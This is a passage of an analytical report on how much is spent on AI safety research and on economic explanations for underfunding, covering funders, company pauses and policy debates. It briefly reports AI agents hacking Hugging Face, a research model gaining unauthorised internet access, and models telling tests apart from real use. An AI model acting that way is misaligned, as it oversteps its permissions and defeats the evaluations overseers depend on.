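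That comparison is a little unfair, because the foundation began the year with only $14 million and received its present stake in OpenAI late in the year, when OpenAI completed its restructuring. But hardly any of the grants can have gone to AI safety research. OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports that $40.5 million went to 208 community organisations across the United States.

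The foundation began funding safety work on a larger scale in 2026. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* describes more than $130 million in grants that the foundation was finalising for "AI resilience". The term covers protection against engineered pandemics, protection against cyberattacks, AI model safety, and AI's effects on young people. Zaremba gives no breakdown, but if each area received a quarter, model safety would get about $33 million, a fifth of Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution.

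Zaremba also expects the foundation to invest more than $1 billion across several programmes over a year, and $25 billion in AI resilience and medical research "in the years ahead". By early December 2026 the foundation had approved $1 billion of commitments in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*. That is far more than in 2025, but it includes spending on diseases and jobs.

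How much the $25 billion will add to AI safety depends on how quickly the foundation spends it and what it funds. If it spent the money evenly over ten years, gave half to AI resilience, and gave a quarter of that half to model safety, model safety would receive about $310 million a year, less than Coefficient Giving committed in August 2026. If the foundation instead spent the money in five years and gave most of it to model safety, it would become the field's largest donor.

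### Research inside AI companies

AI companies also do safety research themselves, and much of it has commercial value. Anthropic keeps its research on safety and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) in-house because the work serves both the public and the business, according to its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). Separating safety spending from product development would therefore require deciding how to divide the salary of a researcher whose work serves both.

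The 5% of computing power that Gan's model initially gives to safety is an assumption, so it doesn't help to measure what companies do. Publications offer indirect evidence. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), an analysis posted in January, used these collections:

| Company | What the analysis counted | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Blog posts | 2016 to 2025 | 59 |
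| Anthropic | Blog posts | 2021 to 2025 | 86 |
| Google DeepMind | Papers in its index | 2023 to 2025 | 233 |

The analyst gave each publication's title to Google's AI model Gemini, which estimated the probability that the publication was about safety, capabilities or something else. The analyst then rounded each safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve for each company to show how its share of safety publications changed over time.

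The safety share rose at OpenAI and seemed to rise slightly at Google DeepMind. It fell steadily at Anthropic, which surprised the analyst because Anthropic has the strongest reputation for safety. The analyst concluded that this reputation mostly dates from around 2023, and that someone judging OpenAI and Anthropic only by their recent output might rank them equally.

The evidence is too weak for that conclusion. The share of research devoted to safety can fall even as the amount of safety research grows. If 8 of a company's 10 posts are about safety in one year and 12 of 30 are in a later year, the share halves from 80% to 40%, but the number of safety posts rises by half. Anthropic has launched many products since 2023, and the analyst acknowledges that the people who build them may have started to publish more.

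The samples are also small. Anthropic's 86 posts average about 17 a year. If half of a company's posts concern safety, chance could move the share in a sample of 17 by 20 percentage points in either direction. The fitted curves reduce this problem by combining data from different years, but they can't correct mistakes in sorting the titles. A title such as "Improving reliability" could describe safety research or an ordinary product improvement.

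The analyst considers the study's biggest fault to be that it counts a short blog post and a year-long project equally, and notes that OpenAI seems more selective than Anthropic about what it posts. DeepMind's index of papers probably gives a better idea of how researchers spend their time, but this makes it hard to compare with the other companies' blogs. The study is a rough guide to what the companies choose to publish. Converting its results into dollars would require knowing how many people and how much computing power each project used.

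### Government money

Some public funding for alignment research comes through the Alignment Project, a fund created by Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. Transformer reported that the fund launched in July 2025 with £15 million. By February 2026 it had passed £27 million, including $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) from OpenAI.

OpenAI provided about a fifth of this £27 million fund, and other companies and charities also contributed. OpenAI's gift is easy to count twice, once as part of the British government's spending and again as company spending.

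The Alignment Project's £27 million fund is small by the standards of recent philanthropy. It is worth about $36 million at the same exchange rate, and Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution is more than four times as large. OpenAI said it chose the Alignment Project partly because the fund already had a large pool of expert-reviewed proposals. Extra money could therefore reach researchers without waiting for a new programme to be set up.

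The Alignment Project pays outside researchers, so its budget doesn't include Britain's spending on the institute's own staff and tests. A full account of government spending would also include the American institute, the European Union's AI regulators, and grants from national research agencies. It would need to separate checks for catastrophic dangers from work on privacy, discrimination and consumer protection, and many officials may do both.

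Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith that government institutes in the United States, Britain and elsewhere had struggled to keep staff. He sees charities as a way to build expertise that regulators could hire later.

### Totals compiled by critics

Critics of the AI safety movement have published much larger totals. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies the culture of technology, argues that a small circle of donors has promoted fear of AI. She estimated that they had given more than $1 billion to work on existential risk from AI (Fortune, 2025). The donors included Moskovitz, Tallinn, the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Moskovitz's organisation disputed her account.

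In October 2026 Weiss-Blatt put the total at nearly $3 billion. That figure combines past grants with projected ones, so it isn't comparable to a single year's spending. As a critic, Weiss-Blatt has a reason to count generously, but the funders' own numbers support a total in the billions if promised grants are included. Coefficient Giving's figures for 2024 to 2026, including its forecast, add up to about $1.5 billion, and the other three grantmakers could bring the total for 2025 and 2026 alone to nearly $2 billion.

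A larger tally is less believable as a measure of AI safety spending. The Bull Moose Project, a group hostile to the movement, claims in a report that a network of donors around Coefficient Giving has spent $5.9 billion and publicly pledged another $37.8 billion. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes the New York Post on the report and calls the Post's presentation deceptive.

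The report's total of $5.9 billion probably includes a great deal of money for global health and farm animal welfare. In the same report, donations to candidates, political groups and AI safety organisations come to a little over $611 million, about a tenth of that total. Coefficient Giving has given away about $7 billion to all causes since 2011, much of it to those two causes.

Campaign spending, such as the super PAC money in the 2026 midterms, should also be counted separately because it funds election campaigns rather than research.

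### Donors whose wealth depends on AI companies

Much of the money for AI safety comes from people who own part of the AI industry. Moskovitz and Tallinn, two of the movement's most influential donors, were early investors in Anthropic, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The newsletter *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Tallinn led the company's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Almost all of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI.

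When these investments rise in value, donors can give more. GiveWell, a charity evaluator that receives money from Coefficient Giving, attributes its renewed support partly to an increase in Good Ventures' assets and to the foundation's wish to spend them faster. GiveWell doesn't say which assets increased. Bass (2026), a critic who wants Congress to investigate Anthropic, claimed in a September post that Good Ventures' shares in the company were worth more than $7.7 billion, up from $500 million early in 2025, and made up most of the foundation's portfolio. Those figures are unconfirmed, but if they are even roughly right, the Anthropic shares alone could pay for several years of grants at the 2026 rate.

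Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 greatly increased the amount donors could give to AI safety. Investors valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, a pledge worth $112 billion at the initial price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Many employees also plan to give, but most cannot sell or donate the bulk of their shares until spring 2027.

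Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that new wealth from AI companies could create $370 billion of charitable assets, mainly through Anthropic and OpenAI. If donors spent a tenth of that each year, they would give $37 billion. The same rate applied to the co-founders' pledge gives $11.2 billion a year:

| Share of the giving that goes to AI safety | At the initial share price | If the price halves |
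|---|---|---|
| 1% | $112 million a year | $56 million a year |
| 10% | $1.1 billion a year | $560 million a year |
| 30% | $3.4 billion a year | $1.7 billion a year |

In the middle row, the co-founders alone would match Coefficient Giving's forecast for 2026. But a fall in Anthropic's share price would cut their giving in proportion, even if they cared just as much about safety. Berger told Smith that Coefficient Giving had "basically no idea" how much it would receive, because Anthropic's donors will each make their own choices.

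Anthropic's own charitable fund depends even more strongly on the company's value. If shareholders approve, Anthropic will commit 5% of its shares, worth $75 billion at the initial valuation, to the fund. The board can add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. If that baseline were $1.5 trillion, a rise to $2.25 trillion could increase the fund to 7% of the shares, worth about $158 billion, more than double its initial value.

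But this $75 billion should not be counted as AI safety money. Anthropic plans to keep its safety research inside the company, and its example of what the fund might do is to help workers whose jobs AI disrupts. Adding the money to the grantmakers' 2026 total would make that total about 50 times as large, though it would pay for no extra safety research.

Coefficient Giving is planning for new donors and wants to build up organisations now, because they need time to hire and plan before they can use larger sums. If the expected money arrives late or never comes, the field could be left with salaries it cannot pay. The field suddenly lost one large donor in 2022, when the collapse of FTX wiped out Bankman-Fried's fortune.

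Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies now depends on those companies' valuations. Redwood, for example, investigated OpenAI's agents while relying on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. If an AI accident drove down the value of AI companies, the donors who fund outside investigations could have less money just when more investigations were needed.

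The same ties raise doubts about independence. Tallinn is the main funder of SaferAI, which rates AI companies' safety practices, and an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* acknowledges that SaferAI's three downgrades are evidence that its ratings aren't simply friendly, but objects that no regulator requires it to disclose such conflicts. Bass argues that evaluators funded by Anthropic's investors cannot judge the company fairly. That doesn't follow from the funding alone, because a grantmaker can protect an evaluator's independence by giving it long grants and taking no control over its findings. Berger denies that Coefficient Giving is the "Anthropic Foundation" and thinks it has less of a personal stake in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI than others do. Outsiders still have a reason to ask for disclosure because of its largest donors' investments.

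## How well the economic reasons explain AI safety spending

All four economic reasons predict that societies will spend too little on AI safety, so low spending can't show which of them is right. Spending might also be low because the danger is small or because there is little useful safety work to fund. A better test would use a prediction that only one explanation makes, such as which safety work gets money, or when.

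Some of this evidence comes from AI companies that interrupted their own work in 2026. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Anthropic delayed the training of its next frontier model from November to January.

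### Safety work that also protects the company

If safety is a public good, we would expect companies to pay for work that improves their products or protects their property, and to neglect work that mainly helps outsiders. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training a model, by more than a month to guard against theft of the model's weights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). The weights are the numbers that store what a model has learned, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The delay partly fits the prediction, because theft could put a dangerous system in the hands of criminals but would also give a rival an expensive asset for free.

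On 30 November, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the delay would last at least six weeks and said he wanted the time to improve alignment as well as security. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from the teams that make its models more capable to alignment and related projects. Alignment helps Anthropic's customers as well as other people, so these steps don't prove that the company will pay for something that mainly benefits others.

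OpenAI's promises in 2026 fit the prediction better. It promised far more for cyberdefence, partly as access to its own products, than for independent safety research that any company could use.

Reputation can give a company a private reason to provide a public good. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "race to the top" that works partly through hiring. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the same practices. This would encourage practices that recruits can see, but not research that few people notice. The evidence is Amodei's own account, and he accepts that commercial competition also pushes companies to cut safety.

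### What Anthropic will do alone

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay from September, had proposed three steps:

- AI companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help.
- Democratic governments seek similar agreements with authoritarian ones.

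Anthropic committed itself only to the first. It took the same position in its October prospectus, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The company would accept the evaluators, but the other measures had to apply across the industry. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes the filing's warning that the rules Anthropic supports could "slow our growth relative to competitors".

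The public-goods explanation predicts this pattern. Anthropic unilaterally takes the step that requires little sacrifice, but makes the steps that require more depend on its rivals. Mowshowitz adds that the company's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Yet Amodei's November essay calls for legal limits on the speed of that process. The two positions are consistent if Anthropic would gain from a limit on everyone but lose from limiting only itself.

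According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, Anthropic revised its policy on dangerous capabilities in February 2026, dropping a commitment to pause and turning some safeguards into "industry-wide recommendations".

Self-interest could also explain the request for common rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a race for market share is dangerous but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. A limit that binds everyone can protect the leader's position. A company might therefore ask for common rules because it fears its rivals will take advantage of its caution, or because it wants to stay ahead of them.

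### How much restraint is a six-week delay?

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) models AI development as a game in which each company does better by pressing on, whatever the others do, although they would all gain if they all held back. Dasdan observed that voluntary pauses "fail to materialize", but some took place in 2026. The model treats restraint as a yes-or-no choice, but a company can also hold back a little.

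Public-goods theory predicts some restraint, but too little. Under the formula used here, a country that bears a quarter of the loss spends half of what is best for the world, and a company that bears 0.5% spends 7%. If each week of delay costs the same, a company that chose a six-week delay by weighing only its own share of the loss should have chosen about a year and a half. Amodei thinks an extra "year or two" could greatly reduce the risk. The 0.5% is an assumption, so the closeness of the two figures means little, but a company can clearly pause for a short time and still do far less than is best for the world.

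The delay could still be expensive. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. If the new model would have raised revenue by a fifth, six weeks without it would cost around $1.6 billion, about as much as the four large grantmakers together could commit in 2026. The cost would be lower if Anthropic caught up later. Counts of AI safety spending omit this cost, so they may understate what a company gives up for safety.

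Strong commercial pressure limits how long any company will wait. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that companies will spend more than $7 trillion expanding AI over five years, and notes that they must outpace competitors to profit from that spending. Anthropic alone has promised to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, by Mowshowitz's count.

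How Anthropic's rivals respond would be a more direct test. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's September proposal within hours, according to Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, but they gave up nothing by agreeing. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, asks whether other companies will slow down. Anthropic has also begun waiting 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones. If other companies use these delays to overtake it, they will be free riding on its caution. If they slow down too, that would support Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' prediction that one firm's credible restraint leads others to follow.

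### Do incidents matter more than estimates?

Scope insensitivity predicts that spending will follow vivid incidents more closely than estimates of how many people could die. Some of the timing fits this prediction. Surveyed AI researchers had already estimated a substantial risk of existential disaster, but the pauses came after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Amodei named that incident as one of two things that convinced him to call for a slowdown, even though it hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage.

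Amodei's argument does consider scale. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His other reason, that AI had begun to speed up its own development, was based on a trend rather than an incident.

People can also respond to an incident because it is evidence of danger. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that current training methods produce dangerous systems, and that an incident like this one has a 50% chance of happening in a given year if they do and a 10% chance if they don't. After seeing the incident, that person should raise their estimate from 5% to about 21%. A sharp change in behaviour may therefore be reasonable even when the incident did little harm.

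Two other facts count against vividness as the main cause. Coefficient Giving doubled its commitments to AI safety in 2025, before the Hugging Face attack. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the delay was not a response to any specific incident. A clear test would compare the response to a vivid incident that taught researchers nothing with the response to a dull discovery that changed their estimates.

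### Does money arrive as the danger approaches?

If politicians neglect AI safety because they look only a few years ahead, public spending on it should rise steeply, and much faster than charitable spending, as the expected danger gets closer. Suppose an official ignores everything more than four years away, while a patient donor discounts the future at 2% a year. When the danger moves from ten years away to three, prevention goes from worthless to valuable for the official, but its value to the donor rises by only 15%.

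The available figures suggest the reverse. The large grantmakers' commitments roughly tripled between 2025 and 2026, and Britain's Alignment Project grew from £15 million to £27 million in about seven months, partly with private money. Nobody has a full count of government spending, so the comparison is weak.

Patient donors can also have good reason to spend quickly. A donor with $3 billion to spend before the danger arrives would give $300 million a year if it were ten years away, but $1 billion a year if it were three years away. The donors' shares in AI companies were rising in value too. The growth in grants is therefore almost no evidence about political horizons.

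Governments may be slow for reasons unrelated to elections. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, points out that Congress can take several years to act, long enough for AI to change completely. He also recalls that policymakers who judged AI by what it could do at the time saw a fairly ordinary technology. Even officials who care about the next decade can make the mistake of judging AI by its current abilities.

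Some politicians have heard the warnings and disagree with them. Mills quotes President Trump's statement that "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" and reports that Trump does not intend to slow AI down. But in an agreement that Amodei cites, the White House has also backed having outside evaluators inside AI companies, which costs little public money.

### Do companies with more to lose take more care?

If being judgment-proof makes companies careless, richer companies should be more careful. Comparing companies gives little support for this. The best-documented pauses of 2026 came from OpenAI and Anthropic, although Trout had judged Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon better able to pay large damages. Other companies may have delayed models without announcing it.

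Anthropic's own history fits better:

| Month in 2026 | Approximate value of the company | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| February | $380 billion | Dropped its commitment to pause |
| June | $965 billion | Said the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier AI |
| November | $1.5 trillion | Delayed pretraining by at least six weeks |

The June figure and statement come from *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (Buntz, 2026). By November, a scandal that cut the share price by a tenth would have cost shareholders $150 billion. A delay that cost $1.6 billion would have paid for itself if it lowered the chance of such a scandal by about one percentage point. But AI also became more capable during those months, and the Hugging Face attack changed the debate, so the table can't show that wealth made Anthropic more careful.

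This incentive is also limited to protecting the company's value. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else. This would be expected if harm to outsiders is an externality, but it is weak evidence because the purpose of a prospectus is to inform investors.

Anthropic is also an unusual company on which to test theories about profit. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its shareholders' interests with those of other people its conduct affects and with the responsible development of AI. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the company's directors, according to Anthropic's filing. If this structure explains the delay, other companies might not delay.

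### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes a different obstacle, the "evidence dilemma". AI is improving quickly, but evidence about its risks emerges slowly. A government that acts early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting may leave people unprotected. Even a government that cared about the whole world and looked centuries ahead would have this problem.

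The report's findings are also consistent with the market-failure explanation. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but most efforts to manage the risks were still voluntary. Under a voluntary system, a careful company bears costs that its rivals can avoid.

Free riding can make the evidence dilemma worse. Information about dangerous behaviour helps everyone, but publishing it may put the company that does so at a disadvantage. Lansing quotes a passage in which Anthropic warns that regulators could use its disclosures to impose stricter requirements on it than on "less transparent competitors". A company in that position has a reason to look for less evidence or to publish less of what it finds. Testing is also becoming harder because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

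### Disagreement about the probability

Experts disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. In a 2022 forecasting tournament (Karger et al., 2023, *Forecasting Existential Risks*), the median estimate that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) and 3% among AI experts. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which both groups had thought unlikely, so their estimates of the danger may also be out of date.

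People at Anthropic have given much higher estimates. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work there, estimated more than 10% within ten years, according to Trent.

The table shows the value of a programme that removes one thousandth of the risk, counting only 340 million Americans at $10 million per life, without discounting. The estimates cover different periods and slightly different outcomes.

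| Source of the estimate | Probability | Value of removing a thousandth of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | $13 billion |
| AI experts in the same tournament | 3% | $102 billion |
| Survey of AI researchers | 5% or 10% | $170 billion or $340 billion |
| Amodei | 10% to 25% | $340 billion to $850 billion |

Even the lowest estimate could justify spending more than the $1.5 billion that the large grantmakers may commit in 2026, if additional money is at least somewhat effective. Doubt about the probability therefore explains low spending only if people also doubt what the money would achieve, or refuse to value small risks this way.

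Low estimates of the risk also can't explain why some people who believe it is high still build the technology. They may think that other companies would take their place, or that their own work makes disaster less likely. Mills reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over safety concerns, still hears employees there ask whether they should stop. The fact that people build a technology they consider so risky is some of the best evidence for the racing explanation, if they mean the estimates they give.

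### Would more money help?

Spending could also be low because the field can't absorb more money. This seems true of grantmakers, who are short of staff, but is a less convincing explanation for companies. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand in October, by Mowshowitz's count, and moved more than 100 people from other teams to safety-related work. The main downside of using skilled people for safety was slower progress elsewhere, which is again a public-goods problem because the company bears the delay while others share the benefit.

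Some experts think extra research would not be enough. Kokotajlo told Mills that he doesn't believe AI can be scaled up safely, and that companies should stop putting their vast computing power into improving models. If he is right, more spending on safety research may achieve little compared with restraint. Safety efforts as a whole, including restraint, could then be severely underfunded even if a small research budget were justified.

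The usefulness of research also changes over time. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023 because that year's models could not deceive people or act coherently on their own. He compares studying their alignment to learning human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, and argues that researchers can learn far more from today's models. This could explain why spending stayed low and then rose, without any failure by donors or governments. But a company that profits from continuing has a reason to conclude that earlier pauses were pointless, and research on the theory of control or on how to inspect AI companies could have been done without better models.

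The field's novelty could also explain low spending, since new institutions start small and funders need time to find good projects. Spending should then rise quickly as the field matures. It has risen quickly, but it would also do so in a badly underfunded field that had started to catch up. Once growth slows, spending should settle near the point where another dollar prevents a dollar of expected loss if novelty was the only problem, but well short of that point if the problem is free riding.

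### The cost of waiting

Many people oppose slowing AI because they expect AI to save lives. Amodei thinks it could help cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

If advanced AI would prevent 10 million deaths a year, a six-week delay would lead to about 1.2 million deaths, and a two-year delay to 20 million. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, the two-year delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.25 percentage points. That reduction is a small part of the risk Amodei estimates, but about two thirds of the superforecasters' 0.38%. People therefore disagree about delay largely because they disagree about how likely extinction is.

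The other common objection concerns strategic advantage. Amodei calls a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. In June, his colleagues Marina Favaro and Jack Clark had favoured having the option to pause, but warned that anyone who kept going while others stopped might take the lead. They also noted that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic：高昂的计算成本是推动IPO的主因* (2026).

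The second objection, that a country could lose its lead, overlaps with the public-goods explanation, because a country with this fear might accept a limit that also bound its rivals. The first objection, that a pause would delay cures, does not overlap, since a worldwide pause would delay them just as much as a national one. Neither objection explains low spending on safety research that delays nothing, because someone who wants the benefits of AI quickly has good reason to pay for research that would make AI safe to use.

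### Is the danger exaggerated?

If the danger is small, AI safety may already have enough money. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that systems based on language models can't reach human intelligence, and compares current models to a cat, according to 华尔街见闻. That comparison is hard to accept now that AI writes most of the code at major AI companies. But a very capable system can still be unlikely to escape control, so LeCun could be right that the danger is overstated even if he is wrong about intelligence.

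Others think the companies exaggerate for profit. Trent calls Anthropic's warnings about existential risk marketing, because saying a product could end the world implies that it is powerful. David Sacks, an investor and informal adviser to Trump, accuses the company of seeking rules that would hurt its competitors.

If the warnings were mainly advertising, they should be strongest when the company is selling something, and the company should sacrifice little to back them up. Anthropic's filing did warn investors about existential risk, but Mowshowitz found that it mentioned the danger only briefly, with less emphasis than Amodei's public essays, and played down the company's willingness to pay for safety. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models, which means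 giving up sales. Both facts count against the simplest version of Trent's argument, although prominent warnings could still attract customers and recruits or win favor with regulators.

Lansing notes that Anthropic opposed a strict California safety bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and later endorsed a much weaker one. A company that wanted mild rules of its own choosing would have done the same, while one that wanted heavy rules to crush small rivals might have supported the first bill.

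The motives of the people giving the warnings can't establish how large the danger is, because a company can profit from a true warning and sincere people can be wrong.

### Comparing the explanations

| Explanation | What it predicts | What is observed | Does this separate it from its rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Companies fund safety that helps themselves, and make costly restraint depend on rivals | Anthropic accepted evaluators alone, asked for industry-wide limits, and delayed training by weeks | Partly; a leader protecting its position would also want common limits |
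| Scope insensitivity | Spending follows vivid incidents more than estimates | Pauses followed incidents at OpenAI, but grants doubled earlier and Anthropic cited no incident | No; incidents also provide evidence |
| Short horizons | Government spending grows fastest as the date approaches | Grants grew faster than the one public fund with comparable figures | Weak evidence against it; politicians may not believe the dates |
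| Missing insurance | Companies with more to lose take more care | Anthropic slowed as its value rose, but richer companies announced less | No; capabilities rose at the same time |
| Low estimates of the risk | People who think the risk is high hold back | Some who estimate 10% or more still build frontier AI | Yes for those people; no for governments |
| Limited absorptive capacity | Money waits for people and projects | Grantmakers lack staff, but Anthropic quickly moved more than 100 people | Partly; it fits charities better than companies |
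| Doubt that money helps | Spending rises when research becomes more useful | Spending rose as models improved | No; dates drew closer and donors grew richer too |
| Novelty of the field | Low early spending, then rapid growth | Grants roughly tripled in a year | Not until growth slows |
| Cost of delay | Opposition to pauses, but support for research that delays nothing | Amodei rejects a full pause and supports more alignment work | Partly; it explains resistance to pauses but not small research budgets |
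| Exaggerated danger | Companies warn loudly and avoid real costs | Anthropic's filing was quieter than its essays, and it delayed a model | Partly, against the marketing version; it says nothing about the true risk |
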